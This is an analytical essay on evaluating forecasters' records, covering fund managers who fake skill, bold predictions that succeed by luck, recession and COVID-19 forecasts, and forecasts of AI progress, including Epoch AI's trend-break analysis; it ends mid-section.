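A manager who could reliably beat the benchmark by 3% a year would be certain to do so for ten years, and an imitator has a 74% chance of matching that record. A skilled manager is therefore only 1.3 times as likely as an imitator to produce it. If one manager in ten is skilled and the rest are imitators, ten such years raise the chance that a manager is skilled from 10% to 13%. That is close to a worst case, because most unskilled managers presumably don't cheat this systematically. Foster and Young doubt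 that anyone uses a scheme as transparent as Oz's, though they think more sophisticated versions probably exist. Beating the benchmark by 20% a year for ten years is much harder to fake, and a skilled manager is about 6 times as likely as an imitator to do it.

Asking for daily returns gives investors thousands more observations but, as with the two advisers, no more information about the one event that matters. The imitator can match each day's tiny gain with a probability very close to 1, and the chance of surviving ten years is still 74%.

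Changing how managers are paid doesn't solve the problem either. If investors hold back all fees for ten years, the imitator still has a 74% chance of collecting. Penalties also fail, because any deposit big enough to drive away imitators who care only about the average result will drive away skilled managers too. Suppose every manager must put down $10 million and lose it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager could have invested that money privately and beaten the benchmark by 34% over ten years, so will want a fee of more than $3.4 million. An imitator has a 74% chance of collecting the fee and a 26% chance of losing the deposit, so on average will also come out ahead if the fee is more than $3.4 million.

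In the published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using their past returns alone. Postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses will not work unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies.

Looking at a fund's positions can reveal a danger that its returns would show only after the money was gone. An investor who looked at Oz's books would see from the first day that the fund would owe $111 million if the stock market rose sharply. But Foster and Young expect that more complex schemes would get past even a detailed audit, and they say it is extremely hard to measure risk in a way that clever trading can't evade.

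### Inspecting an adviser's reasoning

A forecaster has no hidden debts, but giving a shock a low probability makes a record look better than it should in much the same way. If the true chance of a break is 5% a year, the relaxed adviser has an 81% chance of scoring better than the worried one over four years. The relaxed adviser may sincerely believe the 0.5% forecast.

An evaluator can't look at a forecaster's positions, but can ask how the forecaster reached the number and what they would predict if circumstances changed. Suppose both advisers say there is a 10% chance each year that the central bank will lose half its foreign reserves, and that the exchange rate can't break unless this happens. If it does happen, the worried adviser sees a 50% chance of a break within the year, and the relaxed adviser sees a 5% chance. Multiplying each by 10% gives their original forecasts of 5% and 0.5%,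 but the government now knows that they disagree about how likely a break is once the reserves are lost.

The government can also learn from events much faster. If the reserves halve and the exchange rate holds, the evidence favors the relaxed adviser by 0.95 to 0.5, or 1.9 to 1. That is as much as it would learn from 14 quiet years if it knew nothing about the reserves. It may not have to wait at all, because it can look at what happened in other countries that lost half their reserves.

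An adviser might make up a model to justify a number they had already chosen. One way to check is to ask about several other countries and see whether the answers follow from the model. This test is easy to run on an AI adviser, which can answer hundreds of such questions in an afternoon. It can show that the adviser actually uses the model, though the model may still be wrong.

### Trusting whoever called the last shock

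A government that has learned to distrust records from periods when nothing extreme happened may make the opposite mistake and trust whoever predicted the last disaster. A single break favored the worried adviser by 10 to 1, but that figure depended on both advisers having stated their probabilities in advance and agreed on everything else. The public usually finds out who predicted a disaster after it happens, and rarely checks what else they predicted.

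*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points to the economists who became famous for predicting the 2007–08 financial crisis. Forecasters who miss a disaster can suffer for it just as unreasonably. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. The scientists were finally cleared in 2015.

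The forecaster's dilemma described earlier can make even an ideal forecaster look bad. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from a standard normal distribution. One-third of the variance came from something the ideal forecaster could see, and the rest was noise. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. A third forecaster always predicted the average, zero. Their mean squared errors were:

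| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is ten times worse than the ideal forecaster overall but better on the highest outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1. The ideal forecaster could foresee only a third of that, and the rest was luck, so the ideal forecasts in those cases average about 0.7. The extremist's forecasts average 3.2, which is too high but slightly closer to the outcomes.

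The solution is to group the cases by what people forecast instead of by what happened. When the extremist forecasts 3, the outcome averages only 0.5, and the exaggeration is obvious. The problem also disappears when outcomes are easy enough to predict, because then the ideal forecaster sees most extremes coming. Financial crises and earthquakes are not like that. (The weighted scores for tails described earlier also put the ideal forecaster back in first place.)

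### Why a correct call can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgment. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the information seldom predict them. Those who overreact to a striking piece of evidence predict them much more often, and therefore make most of the correct extreme predictions as well as most of the false ones.

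In a simplified example with invented numbers, inflation jumps in 50 of 1,000 quarters. A warning sign appears before 30 of those jumps and in 95 quarters when no jump follows, so the chance of a jump after the sign is 30 out of 125, or 24%. A careful forecaster who has to name the more likely outcome always says "no jump" and is wrong 50 times. Another forecaster predicts a jump whenever the sign appears. This second forecaster makes all 30 correct calls of a jump but is worse overall, with 115 errors (95 false alarms and 20 misses).

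If the careful forecaster could give a probability, it would be 24% after the sign appeared, nearly five times the usual 5%. That would be a more useful warning than a plain yes or no, but nobody would remember the forecaster as having called the jump.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on real forecasts. Denrell (2013) reports in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that people in the experiments whose wild bets succeeded were on average the worst predictors. The real forecasts came from a *Wall Street Journal* survey in which economists predicted interest rates and inflation. The analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, had the worst overall accuracy, with an average error of 41.5% compared with 17.4% for the others.

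Denrell's other example is Sung Won Sohn, who predicted high inflation in the last period of the data, when most economists expected it to be low, and came closest to the actual outcome. Sohn credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

According to a critical post on the trading blog Daily Speculations, the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and an outcome or forecast counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. The correlation between a forecaster's rate of correct extreme calls and their average error was 0.53. The post's objection is that this link is partly built into the measure, because people who stray far from the average forecast will tend to have larger errors. That is true, but the theory relies on the same mechanism.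 A correct extreme call should reduce the caller's average error, so the positive correlation has to come from their mistakes on other questions.

The objection to the short period is stronger. All the forecasters faced the same few surprises, so 55 people over three years provide much less evidence than 55 separate trials would. A correlation of 0.53 also accounts for only about 28% of the variation in accuracy, so some people who make bold calls could still be good forecasters.

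Interest rates are also unusually hard to forecast. Mitchell and Pearce, who studied interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts from the same newspaper's panel, found that most economists couldn't beat a random-walk forecast, which predicts no change. Where almost nobody has skill, a correct bold call is nearly always luck, and the result might be different for a process that specialists understand better. Mitchell and Pearce also found signs that independent forecasters made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. Some independents may have been seeking attention, which would make their bold calls a poor guide to what they believed.

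Denrell concludes that successful bold predictions don't signal competence, and that even two in a row are more likely to be a fluke. He adds that Taleb may owe his reputation to the fact that "we all have been seduced by a few hits". This is a reasonable warning about anyone famous for predicting a market crash, but it doesn't affect Taleb's mathematics.

### When a called shock counts

Denrell's conclusion is too strong if the forecaster has kept a full record. Imagine a skilled forecaster who sounds the alarm before 60% of crises and in 10% of other years, and a crank who sounds it at random in 30% of all years. Calling a crisis favors skill by 0.6 to 0.3, or 2 to 1. Each quiet year without an alarm favors skill by 0.9 to 0.7, and each false alarm favors the crank by 3 to 1. Over ten years with one crisis, the totals are:

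| Record | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Called the crisis, no false alarms | 19 to 1 for skill |
| Called the crisis, one false alarm | 5 to 1 for skill |
| Called the crisis, two false alarms | 1.3 to 1 for skill |
| Called the crisis, three false alarms | 3 to 1 for the crank |
| Missed the crisis, no false alarms | 5.5 to 1 for skill |

Most of the evidence in the first row comes from the nine years in which the forecaster gave no warning. The last row shows that missing the crisis but giving no false alarms is slightly better evidence of skill than predicting it and giving one false alarm. However, someone who never predicts a crisis would have the same record as the forecaster who missed it, so that record can't distinguish a skilled forecaster from a complacent one.

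Repeated correct calls help because each one doubles the odds that the forecaster is skilled. But if 200 cranks are making predictions, about 60 will call any particular crisis, 18 will call two in a row and 5 will call three. Someone who looks for a skilled forecaster after the third crisis will therefore find several candidates even if nobody has any skill. The number of forecasters matters as much as the number of correct calls. If only one forecaster in twenty is skilled and the rest are cranks, even the 19 to 1 record leaves just an even chance that its owner is skilled.

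A forecaster can also earn more credit by saying in advance how the shock will happen. Someone who expects a banking crisis because households can't repay their mortgages should expect missed payments to rise first, followed by losses at the lenders with the most of those loans. If events unfold in that order, luck is a much less plausible explanation. If a war causes the crisis instead, the forecaster was right about the date but deserves little credit. Sohn's jeans would have been better evidence if he had also said which wages and prices should rise next, because others could then have checked his explanation as well as his forecast.

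## Forecasts at turning points in recessions and at the start of COVID-19

Economists have published dated forecasts of growth for decades, and in early 2020 superforecasters, epidemiologists and members of the public made dated forecasts about COVID-19. These records show what people expected before a large change, while it was happening, and after it was obvious.

A turning point in a series is a trend break if the series then keeps its new rate of change, and a jump if the series shifts once to a new level and then continues at the old rate. Suppose a series has been rising by 2 a year:

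| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 |
| Trend break in year 3 | 102 | 104 | 109 | 114 | 119 |
| Jump in year 3 | 102 | 104 | 109 | 111 | 113 |

In year 3 nobody can tell the trend break from the jump by looking at the numbers, and in a noisy series the 109 might just be a good year. (For an epidemic, which grows by multiplying, the rate of change that matters is the percentage growth.)

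An adviser can help at a turning point in three ways:

- by *anticipating* it, which means giving it a raised probability before it begins;
- by *recognizing* it soon after it begins;
- by *revising far enough*, which means moving the forecast as far as the new evidence justifies.

### Recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, studied growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They used the average forecast of private economists and the forecast of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and counted any year in which output fell as a recession. There were 153 recessions, in about 12% of the years they studied. The private economists' record was as follows:

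| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

In the spring before a recession year, economists almost never forecast that output would fall. They were better at recognizing trouble as the year went on, and lowered their forecasts between April and October in 134 of the 153 cases. Some of those cuts mean little, because forecasts tend to drift down before ordinary years too, but forecasts for recession years began to fall below the usual path around the middle of the preceding year. The cuts were much too small. By October only 14 forecasts predicted a fall in output,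 and the following April, with a quarter of the recession year already over, the average forecast was still two points too high.

The IMF did no better, forecasting 6 of the recessions by April of the preceding year and 113 by October of the recession year. Its errors correlated above 0.9 with those of the private economists, so a government that consulted both would have had hardly any more warning than if it had consulted only one.

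The 153 recessions are not independent tests, because 40 of them happened in 2009, after the same financial crisis. Some also weren't turning points. Greece's economy shrank every year from 2008 to 2013, so after the first year a forecaster only had to predict that the slump would continue. Of the 70 recessions before 2008, private economists forecast none in April of the preceding year and one by October. Of the 83 from 2008 on, they forecast 5 in April and 10 by October, and continuing slumps may explain part of the improvement.

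### Why the warnings came late

One possible reason economists failed to predict recessions is that they had too little information, because data arrive late or the shocks that cause recessions are unpredictable. An and colleagues tested part of this explanation by leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis. The results hardly changed, so surprise crises of that kind are not the main reason.

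Economists may also avoid predicting a recession because a false alarm would hurt their reputation more than a correct call would help it. But that would not explain why they missed booms too. In years of unusually fast growth, the average forecast was still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December. An and colleagues take this as some support for a different explanation, that economic models can't generate large departures from normal growth.

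The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that people take in good or bad news slowly. If forecasts reflected all the available news, one revision would not help predict the next. But An and colleagues found that when private economists cut a forecast by one point between October and April, they cut it by another 0.35 points, on average, by the following October. For the IMF, the average further cut was 0.21 points. In recession years the pattern was weaker and could not be distinguished from zero, so slow reactions to old news probably explain only a small part of the largest errors.

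The study doesn't test whether the economists were being cautious about a rare event. Suppose an economist sees a 30% chance that output will fall by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 3%. The average is growth of 1.5%, which counts as a miss if the recession happens. With those two outcomes, the chance of recession would have to exceed 60% before the average fell below zero. Looking only at recession years also creates the forecaster's dilemma, in which even an ideal forecaster seems too optimistic.

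The count of 5 out of 153 therefore doesn't prove bad judgment. Caution and real ignorance could account for most of the early misses. The predictable pattern of revisions is the clearest sign of avoidable error, because it is measured over all years, not just those that ended badly. An evaluator needs economists' probabilities to find out whether they saw a risk that they thought was less than 50% likely.

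### The American recession that did not come

Many of the recession probabilities economists gave before 2023 were far too high. In October 2022, Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a US recession within 12 months at 100%, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). The consensus was about 65% for most of 2023, according to a Fortune commentary (2023). The economy grew instead, and economists raised their growth forecasts by about two percentage points over the year.

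A 65% forecast should fail about a third of the time, so one failure is weak evidence against the people who made it. The Brier score for that failure is 0.42. If they had forecast 100%, which should never fail, the same miss would have received the worst possible Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule.

The economists were also slow to change their minds. The Associated Press' *Survey* (2023) reported that in February 2023, 58% of 48 business economists expected a recession that year, the same share as in December. But the share who thought it would begin by the end of March had halved, to a quarter. Employers had just added more than half a million jobs in a month and unemployment was at its lowest since 1969, so many economists predicted a later start. By July, 71% put the chance of a recession in the next year at 50% or less, according to Fortune. The following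 February, Wiseman (2024) reported that only a quarter expected one in 2024.

This episode counts against the idea that economists are always too afraid of a false alarm to predict a recession, though perhaps they are less afraid when most of their colleagues are predicting one too. The episode fits better with the idea that they relied too much on past patterns. The consultancy Beacon Economics blames the yield curve, which inverted in July 2022, when long-term interest rates fell below short-term ones. An inversion had preceded each of the five recessions before COVID-19. But a signal that precedes only 80% of recessions would still have a one-in-three chance of preceding five in a row. Those five recessions also don't show how often the curve inverts without a recession following.

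In March 2026, economists polled by the *Wall Street Journal* gave a median 30% chance of a recession within a year, with individual answers from 1% to 85%, according to Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities* (2026). The newspaper also asked how high the price of oil would have to go to push that chance above 50%. The answers ranged from $90 to $200 a barrel and averaged $138. If oil passes the price an economist named, anyone can check whether that economist raised the forecast above 50%.

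### The first 200,000 COVID-19 cases

On January 28, 2020, when the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 2,798 coronavirus cases, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open asked how many the WHO would have reported by March 20. The highest of the five ranges offered was "more than 200,000" (Good Judgment Open, *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported*, 2020).

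The company's superforecasters made forecasts on the same question:

| Date | 100,000 to 200,000 | More than 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| February 20 | not reported | 3% |
| Early March | 96%, the peak | 4% at most |
| March 13 | 86% | 13% |
| March 19 | | the WHO's count passes 200,000 |

The February figure comes from *New blog*, a notice from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that works on communicating risk. According to the notice, the forecasters saw no reason to revise the figure two weeks later. The March figures come from Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a weekly bulletin that published the forecasts at the time.

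Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, later presented the same forecasts as a success, reporting that in early February the team had predicted 100,000 to 200,000 cases and that the world reached 200,000 one day before the deadline. China had reported only about 24,000 cases in early February, so the team was right to expect at least a fourfold increase. But its range was still wrong, and a month later the team was almost certain that the count would fall within it.

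Extrapolating from the total number of cases was misleading. On February 20 the total stood at about 76,000, with only about 1,000 cases outside China. It was rising slowly because China's outbreak was slowing. The turning point began in the rest of the world, where there were still too few cases to affect the total much. For the total to pass 200,000 by the deadline, cases outside China had to grow more than a hundredfold in a month, doubling about every four days, and they did.

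By March 13 the change was visible in the total as well. The WHO had counted 125,288 cases on March 12, up about 7,000 in a day, after a rise of about 5,000 the day before. At 7,000 new cases a day, the total would reach 181,000 by March 20. But the latest rise was 5.9%, up from 4.4% a day earlier, and growth of 5.9% a day would bring the total to about 198,000. Countries might have brought the growth under control within the week, but a forecast near 50% would have been easy to defend. The superforecasters, at 13%, seem not to have revised their forecast far enough.

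Their economic forecasts had the same weakness. In January 2020, about 20 superforecasters gave an 18% chance that US output would fall for two quarters in a row before April 2021, and none of them mentioned the virus. In March nearly all of them did, and the average forecast doubled to 36%, according to Quartz's *The chance of a US recession in 2020 may have doubled since January* (2020). On March 6, Eurasia Group reported that superforecasters saw a 51% chance that the euro area would have no quarter of contraction in 2020, down from 78% a month before, and about a 12% chance that it would have two or more. Output fell in both the US and the euro area in each of the first two quarters of 2020.

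Professional economists were no better at judging the size of the change. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey published on March 12, economists forecast on average that US output would shrink at an annual rate of 0.1% in the second quarter (EconomicGreenfield, *The March 2020 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey*, 2020). A month earlier, the same panel had expected growth of 1.9%. Output actually fell at a rate of about 30%. By April 7, less than a month after the March survey, all 45 business economists in another poll said the US was already in recession (McIntyre, *100% of Major Economist Group Say US Is in Recession*, 2020).

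Some people did warn early. The economist Jeffrey Frankel wrote on February 24, when most forecasters were still optimistic, that the outbreak had made a global downturn more likely (Harvard Gazette, 2020). Shannon Gifford, a superforecaster who worked for the mayor of Denver, told Law that she had raised the possibility of an economic crash with colleagues in January. Both deserve credit, but the Gazette's description of Frankel's warning includes no probability, and Gifford gave her account after the fact.

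### What the 3% forecast proves

If 40 unrelated events each have a 3% chance of happening, there is a 70% chance that at least one will, and people will remember that one. This miss is five times as likely from an overconfident forecaster, whose 3% events happen 15% of the time, as from a calibrated one, whose 3% events happen 3% of the time. But about twelve other 3% forecasts in which nothing happened would cancel that evidence of overconfidence. Superforecasters had answered hundreds of earlier questions and were well calibrated on them.

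That is a good defense of their general calibration but a weaker one of their judgment about epidemics, because success on elections and ceasefires can't show whether they gave sensible probabilities to the spread of a new virus. Their early March forecast is also harder to excuse than their February one, since they had two more weeks of evidence and had become more certain. But critics shouldn't count the case forecast and the two recession forecasts as three separate failures, because all three depended on how far the virus would spread.

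It is uncertain whether anyone could have done much better in February. The Slate Star Codex post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* points out that the US stock market reached a record high on February 12. Anthony Fauci told KFF Health News that in January it was reasonable to expect something like SARS or MERS, two earlier coronaviruses that never caused a pandemic. But on January 25, Imperial College London estimated that each infected person would infect 2.6 others, according to the timeline in Windows on Theory (2020). Epidemiologists therefore had a reason to expect rapid growth wherever containment failed, though nobody knew where it would fail.

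Superforecasters did better once the pandemic was under way. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) reviewed nine of their questions about the return of sports, entertainment, travel and schools, and found the forecasts exceptionally accurate on eight and middling on the ninth. This is the company's assessment of its own work, and it covers only nine questions. The questions were also more about how governments and businesses would respond to a known shock than about anticipating one.

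The superforecasters missed at least one later turning point, the speed of vaccine development. In May 2020, they gave only a 9% chance that a vaccine would be widely available before April 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *'Superforecasters' Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). Fauci, a public-health official, judged the technology better than these generalists did, saying that month that there was a "good chance" of having a vaccine by the end of the year. US regulators authorized the first one in December, and nearly 100 million Americans had received at least one dose by the end of March 2021.

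In the March 2020 interview *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), Tetlock said that simple extrapolation was proving hard to beat in a small COVID-19 tournament his team was running. He said the skill lies in knowing when to depart from the trend.

### Whether experts and the public gave wide enough ranges

Forecasters can allow for a turning point they don't expect by giving a wide range. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed about 19 infectious-disease modelers each week for 13 weeks between February and May 2020. They averaged the modelers' probability distributions into one forecast of US cases at the end of the week.

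In the first four surveys, the pooled median was 51% too low on average. In the other nine, it was 2.5% off on average, though errors in opposite directions may have partly canceled out. All 13 of the pooled 90% ranges contained the actual count. McAndrew and Reich suggest that the ranges may have been too wide, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 25% chance of giving 13 ranges that all contained the actual count.

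The experts' forecasts of deaths were better. On March 16, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the pooled forecast gave about a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year, and the count reached 336,802. Later that month, a computer model that the federal government used predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The pooled ranges for deaths were very wide (one started at 6,000 and another reached 1.7 million), but a narrow range would have been hard to justify at that stage. The experts may have predicted the yearly toll better than the next week's count because weekly counts depended on how quickly testing expanded, whereas the yearly toll depended more on how epidemics grow.

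Individual ranges were much less reliable. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople in April 2020, asking each for a best estimate for the end of the year and a range with a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Laypeople whose range did |
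|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

If people had been well calibrated, the last two columns would all read about 75%. Experts did much better than laypeople but were still badly overconfident. Laypeople greatly overestimated how deadly each infection was and underestimated how many there would be. Those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test did somewhat better, but their ranges still held the outcome only 10% to 27% of the time. (The outcomes for infections and fatality rates are themselves estimates, so the result for UK deaths is the most reliable.)

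The two studies don't contradict each other. If one expert says 20,000 to 40,000 deaths and another says 60,000 to 100,000, each range is narrow, but a pooled forecast covers both. Disagreement between experts makes up for some of the uncertainty that each overlooks. The experts also differed in background, since McAndrew and Reich recruited specialists in modeling infectious disease, while only 19 of the 140 British experts were epidemiologists. A government that relies on one adviser doesn't get the benefit of pooling and should expect that adviser's range to be too narrow.

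A single forecaster can still give a suitably wide range. On March 25, the superforecaster Tom Liptay gave an 80% range of 3,000 to 50,000 for US deaths by April 13, with a best estimate of 12,000. The actual number was 22,108, according to UnHerd. Liptay thought an early forecast should have ranged from very few American deaths to millions.

A question's wording can keep forecasters from expressing that kind of uncertainty. On February 21, Good Judgment Open asked how many COVID-19 deaths the WHO would report by June 1. The highest answer was "more than 5,500", and the count passed that on March 15. By June 1 it was about 370,000. Someone who expected 6,000 deaths would have chosen the same answer and received the same score as someone who expected a third of a million.

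### Acting on a small chance

The Slate Star Codex post argues that the larger failure was in how people acted on the probabilities. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic should have supported serious preparations without waiting to be convinced that it would happen. The post praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci for urging people to prepare for COVID-19 in February 2020. Tufekci had given a similar warning in 2014 about Ebola, which infected about 30,000 people, mostly in three countries. The COVID-19 warning was right as a prediction and the Ebola warning was wrong, but both may have been good advice.

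Tetlock warned in the March interview that exaggerating risks to prompt more action leads to crying wolf. If epidemiologists had claimed a 40% chance of a pandemic every year, five years in a row without one would have given people good reason to stop listening. A 3% forecast would have remained credible after those years and could still have justified inexpensive precautions.

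## Forecasts of AI progress before and after the trend changed

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

AI improved much faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

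| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Each result alone favors the experts over the superforecasters by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were unrelated, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. Like the superforecasters, the experts didn't expect most of these results.

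Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology and less accurate on AI. A general habit of expecting little change would produce this pattern without special insight into either field. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

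### Simple baselines and views on extinction

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities that kept moving as before. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have beaten the "no change" baseline, but it didn't beat the trend baseline.

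A forecaster could therefore score well on these questions through excellent judgment or just by extending the past trend. Extending it sensibly still takes some skill, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters had different views on the risk of human extinction and other long-run catastrophes, and found correlations close to zero in every case. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15, so a weak link could have gone undetected. Luck on the 38 questions could also hide a stronger link. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views would appear as only 0.15.

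Nobody can score forecasts of extinction yet, so even a strong correlation would have shown only what good short-run forecasters believe about extinction, not whether they are right. The null result means that a government can't use these scores to choose between advisers who are worried about extinction and those who aren't, but short-run and long-run skill may still be related.

Some of the remaining questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

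### How Epoch AI found a trend break

To tell whether AI progress has changed pace, researchers need to put models from different years on one scale. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest score so far when they came out. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend:

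score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here t is the date and τ is the date of the bend. The best score rises by b points per year before the bend and by b + c points per year after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend and chose the one with the smallest total squared error.

That date was April 8, 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI used tests that penalize the extra flexibility. The bent line still scored better, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning someone who began with even odds should favor it by almost 6 to 1.

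Epoch AI found a similar change in the "time horizon" measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. Growth in time horizons sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested curves on how well they predicted new data, because a curve can fit the past well and still predict badly. For each of four measures of AI capability, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score for mathematics.

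On those three, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. They started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

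The jump helps explain why the bend in the earlier analysis came five months before the first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's latest data, the two lines are 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and their slopes differ by 7.8 points a year. If we extend them backwards, they cross 4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A curve that can bend but not jump will therefore tend to place the change months too early.

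### Whether the acceleration was real

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and AI companies haven't focused their training on such tasks. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

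The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in these subjects automatically, which makes them well suited to the kind of training that produced reasoning models. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

A more basic objection is that the acceleration could be partly a measurement artefact. A benchmark can show that one model did better than another, but not how much more capable it is. The index turns scores into distances by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, so going from 27% to 50% on a test counts as the same gain as going from 50% to 73%. Other curves might fit the scores about as well and give different distances. People also design new benchmarks to separate the latest models, so the benchmarks change along with the models. If these changes exaggerated the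 gaps between the top models in 2024, the index could show an acceleration even if the models had not improved unusually fast. METR's tasks might have a similar problem, in which case the two measures would not confirm each other.

This matters more to a government than to a forecaster who wants a good score. A benchmark question resolves on the published number, so anyone who kept extending the old trend would have scored badly whatever that number means. But the government wants to know whether AI is becoming more useful or dangerous at a faster rate, which the index alone can't show.

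### A good record without foreseeing the break

A forecast made in April 2024 by extending the old trend to December 2025 would have put the best model at about 142 instead of 154. That is about 12 points too low, because the old and new rates differ by 7.1 points a year and the dates are about 1.7 years apart. OpenAI's o1 had already reached 142 in December 2024.

Forecasting only three months ahead would have been much easier. In the simplified series below, the best score is 128 in April 2024, when its rate of increase changes from 8 points a year to 15. The short-range forecaster assumes that the next quarter's rise will equal the last one.

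| Date | Actual score | Forecast made in April 2024 | Forecast made three months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 131.8 | 130 | 130 |
| October 2024 | 135.5 | 132 | 135.5 |
| January 2025 | 139.3 | 134 | 139.3 |
| January 2026 | 154.3 | 142 | 154.3 |

The short-range forecaster is 1.8 points too low once and then right every time. Real scores are noisier, so the forecaster would take longer to notice the change and would miss several times, but each miss would still be small. After two years this person would have an excellent record on AI progress without having foreseen the most important change in it. Of the three abilities that help at a turning point, the forecaster would have shown recognition and revision but not anticipation.

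The forecaster wouldn't need to know why progress had sped up, or exactly when. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's interval for the date of the speedup was still 17 months wide, but anyone who kept refitting the trend line to recent scores would have had roughly the right slope long before then. To test whether an adviser can do more than refit the line, an evaluator could compare the adviser's short-range forecasts with a line refitted at each date, and separately score their forecasts for two or three years ahead.

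### The AI 2025 survey

The AI Digest, an online publication, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast AI progress over the year. Epoch AI's analysis covers 421 participants, half of whom expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecasts were as follows:

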